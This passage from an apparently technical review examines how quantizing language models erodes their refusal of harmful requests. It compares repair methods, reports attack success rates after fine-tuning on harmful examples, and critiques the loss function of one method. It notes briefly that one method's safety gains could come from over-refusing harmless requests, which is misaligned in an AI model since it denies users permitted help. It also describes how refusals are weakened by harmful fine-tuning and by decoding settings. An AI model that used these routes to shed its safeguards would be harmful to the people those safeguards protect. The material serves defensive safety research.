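| Original, 16 bits | 12.6 GB | 0.3% | 6.65 | 71.4% |
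| AQLM | 2.8 GB | 18.5% | 6.40 | 67.2% |
| LLM-QAT | 3.5 GB | 16.9% | 6.71 | 66.5% |
| QLoRA | 2.8 GB | 42.5% | 6.44 | 63.9% |
| Q-resafe | 3.5 GB | 1.8% | 7.14 | 69.7% |

The repair added no storage compared with LLM-QAT and appears to add 0.7 GB compared with the other two. These sizes are doubtful because the study lists the same ones for compressed copies of Gemma-7B, which should be larger given that the original Gemma takes 17.1 GB.

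The three ordinary methods also fine-tune the model, so rounding may not have caused all of the damage. After training on 10 harmful examples, attack success reached 71 to 85% with those methods and 13.5% with Q-resafe. Training the uncompressed model on the same examples also raised its rate, to 50.0%. The evaluation measured compliance and general helpfulness but not over-refusal, so some of Q-resafe's improvement could come from refusing harmless requests.

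Even so, repair training seems to protect refusals better than extra bits do. With harmless training data, the repaired copies had attack success rates of 5.9% at 3 bits and 12.4% at 2 bits. The repaired 3-bit copy did better than every unrepaired 8-bit copy, whose rates ranged from 10.5% to 41.7%. The standard 4-bit repair took 1.2 hours on a graphics processor. Limiting the changes to the top 20% of weights reduced this to half an hour but left attack success at 13.9%.

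A variant without training keeps the safety-critical weights at 16 bits and rounds the rest to 4 bits. Attack success on Llama, averaged over six sampling settings chosen to weaken refusals, was 24.6% for the original model, 36.4% with AWQ and 25.0% with the variant. The variant nearly removes the damage from AWQ, but if it also protects the default 60% of weights, it adds 7.2 bits per weight, while the trained repair adds none.

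### Better rounding at the same size

A quantizer can often protect behaviour without extra bits by choosing different rounded values. Suppose two weights each lie 0.4 of a step above the nearest level, and the output for some input is their sum. Rounding both down changes the output by −0.8 steps. Rounding one down and the other up changes it by −0.4 + 0.6 = 0.2 steps. The squared error in the weights rises from 0.32 to 0.52, but the size of the output error falls by three quarters and the file length doesn't change.

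Rounding a model with 8 billion weights involves about 8 billion choices, one per weight. Preserving 1,000 yes-or-no decisions imposes at most 1,000 bits' worth of conditions, so some choice of rounding plausibly satisfies them all. But such a rounding may not exist, and even if one does, a search may not find it and it may not work on new prompts.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, search for better rounding with an objective that includes alignment. Before rounding, they replace the product WX of weights and inputs with (WT)(T⁻¹X). The two are equal at full precision but round differently, so training can adjust T to improve the rounded model. The loss is roughly

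KL(aligned ‖ copy) − α · KL(base ‖ copy),

with α = 0.75. The first term keeps the copy close to the aligned model, and the second pushes it away from the base model. The first uses only the aligned model's 500 likeliest tokens, and the second the 500 whose probabilities alignment changed most. Calibration takes 128 samples of Wikipedia text and no safety data. The learned transforms merge into the weights, so they add no delay when the model runs.

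With both weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1% on SafetyBench, the multiple-choice test, compared with 62.6% for the original model and 57.5% for the best rival method. Average accuracy on 11 general tasks was 65.5%, against 65.3% for the rival. SafetyBench gains were smaller on Llama-2-7B (49.7% against 48.9%) and Qwen2-7B (66.8% against 66.5%), and general scores for these models fell by 1.1 and 0.6 points. Minimizing squared output error within the same framework gave the lowest such error but only 57.2% on SafetyBench.

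This is weak evidence about refusals, because Kharinaev and colleagues found that a Llama model with its refusal directions removed scored as well on SafetyBench as the intact model. Wee and colleagues also report better resistance to harmful requests in Qwen2-7B.

Their loss is also flawed. With α = 1 and all tokens included, it has no minimum, although the appendix argues that it is lowest when the copy matches the aligned model exactly. If the base model gives a token a higher probability than the aligned model does, the loss keeps falling as the copy's probability for that token approaches zero. This may explain why perplexity rose to about 69,000 in that setting. Restricting the tokens kept perplexity at 8.43.

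In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) use quantization to repair safety lost in fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on data that included harmful examples, then rounded its weights and activations to 8 bits. For harmless prompts, their quantizer reproduces each layer's output. For harmful ones, it pushes the activations away from the harmless side of a boundary learned from the original aligned model. On average, the share of harmful replies fell from 37.3% to 7.6% and general accuracy fell from 47.9% to 47.2%, while the weights took half the space. The safety gain needed no extra storage, but this result doesn't show that the method would restore refusals lost to rounding.

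In Kaya's copies of Qwen2.5-3B, extra bits did not reliably reduce the shift towards compliance with the compliant opening in place. The shift was 6.2 points at 4.50 bits per weight, 8.0 at 4.77 bits with some weights at 6 bits, and 4.1 at 5.00 bits with smaller groups. Q4_K_M also uses 5.00 bits but caused no significant shift.

Better rounding can only choose among the values the format allows. Zhou and colleagues found that 2-bit copies whose computation had collapsed could not recover without retraining. Moving 8 billion weights from 2 bits to 3 would add 1 GB, but a collapsed copy also misses its ordinary quality target, so that gigabyte does not count as extra storage for protecting aligned behaviour.
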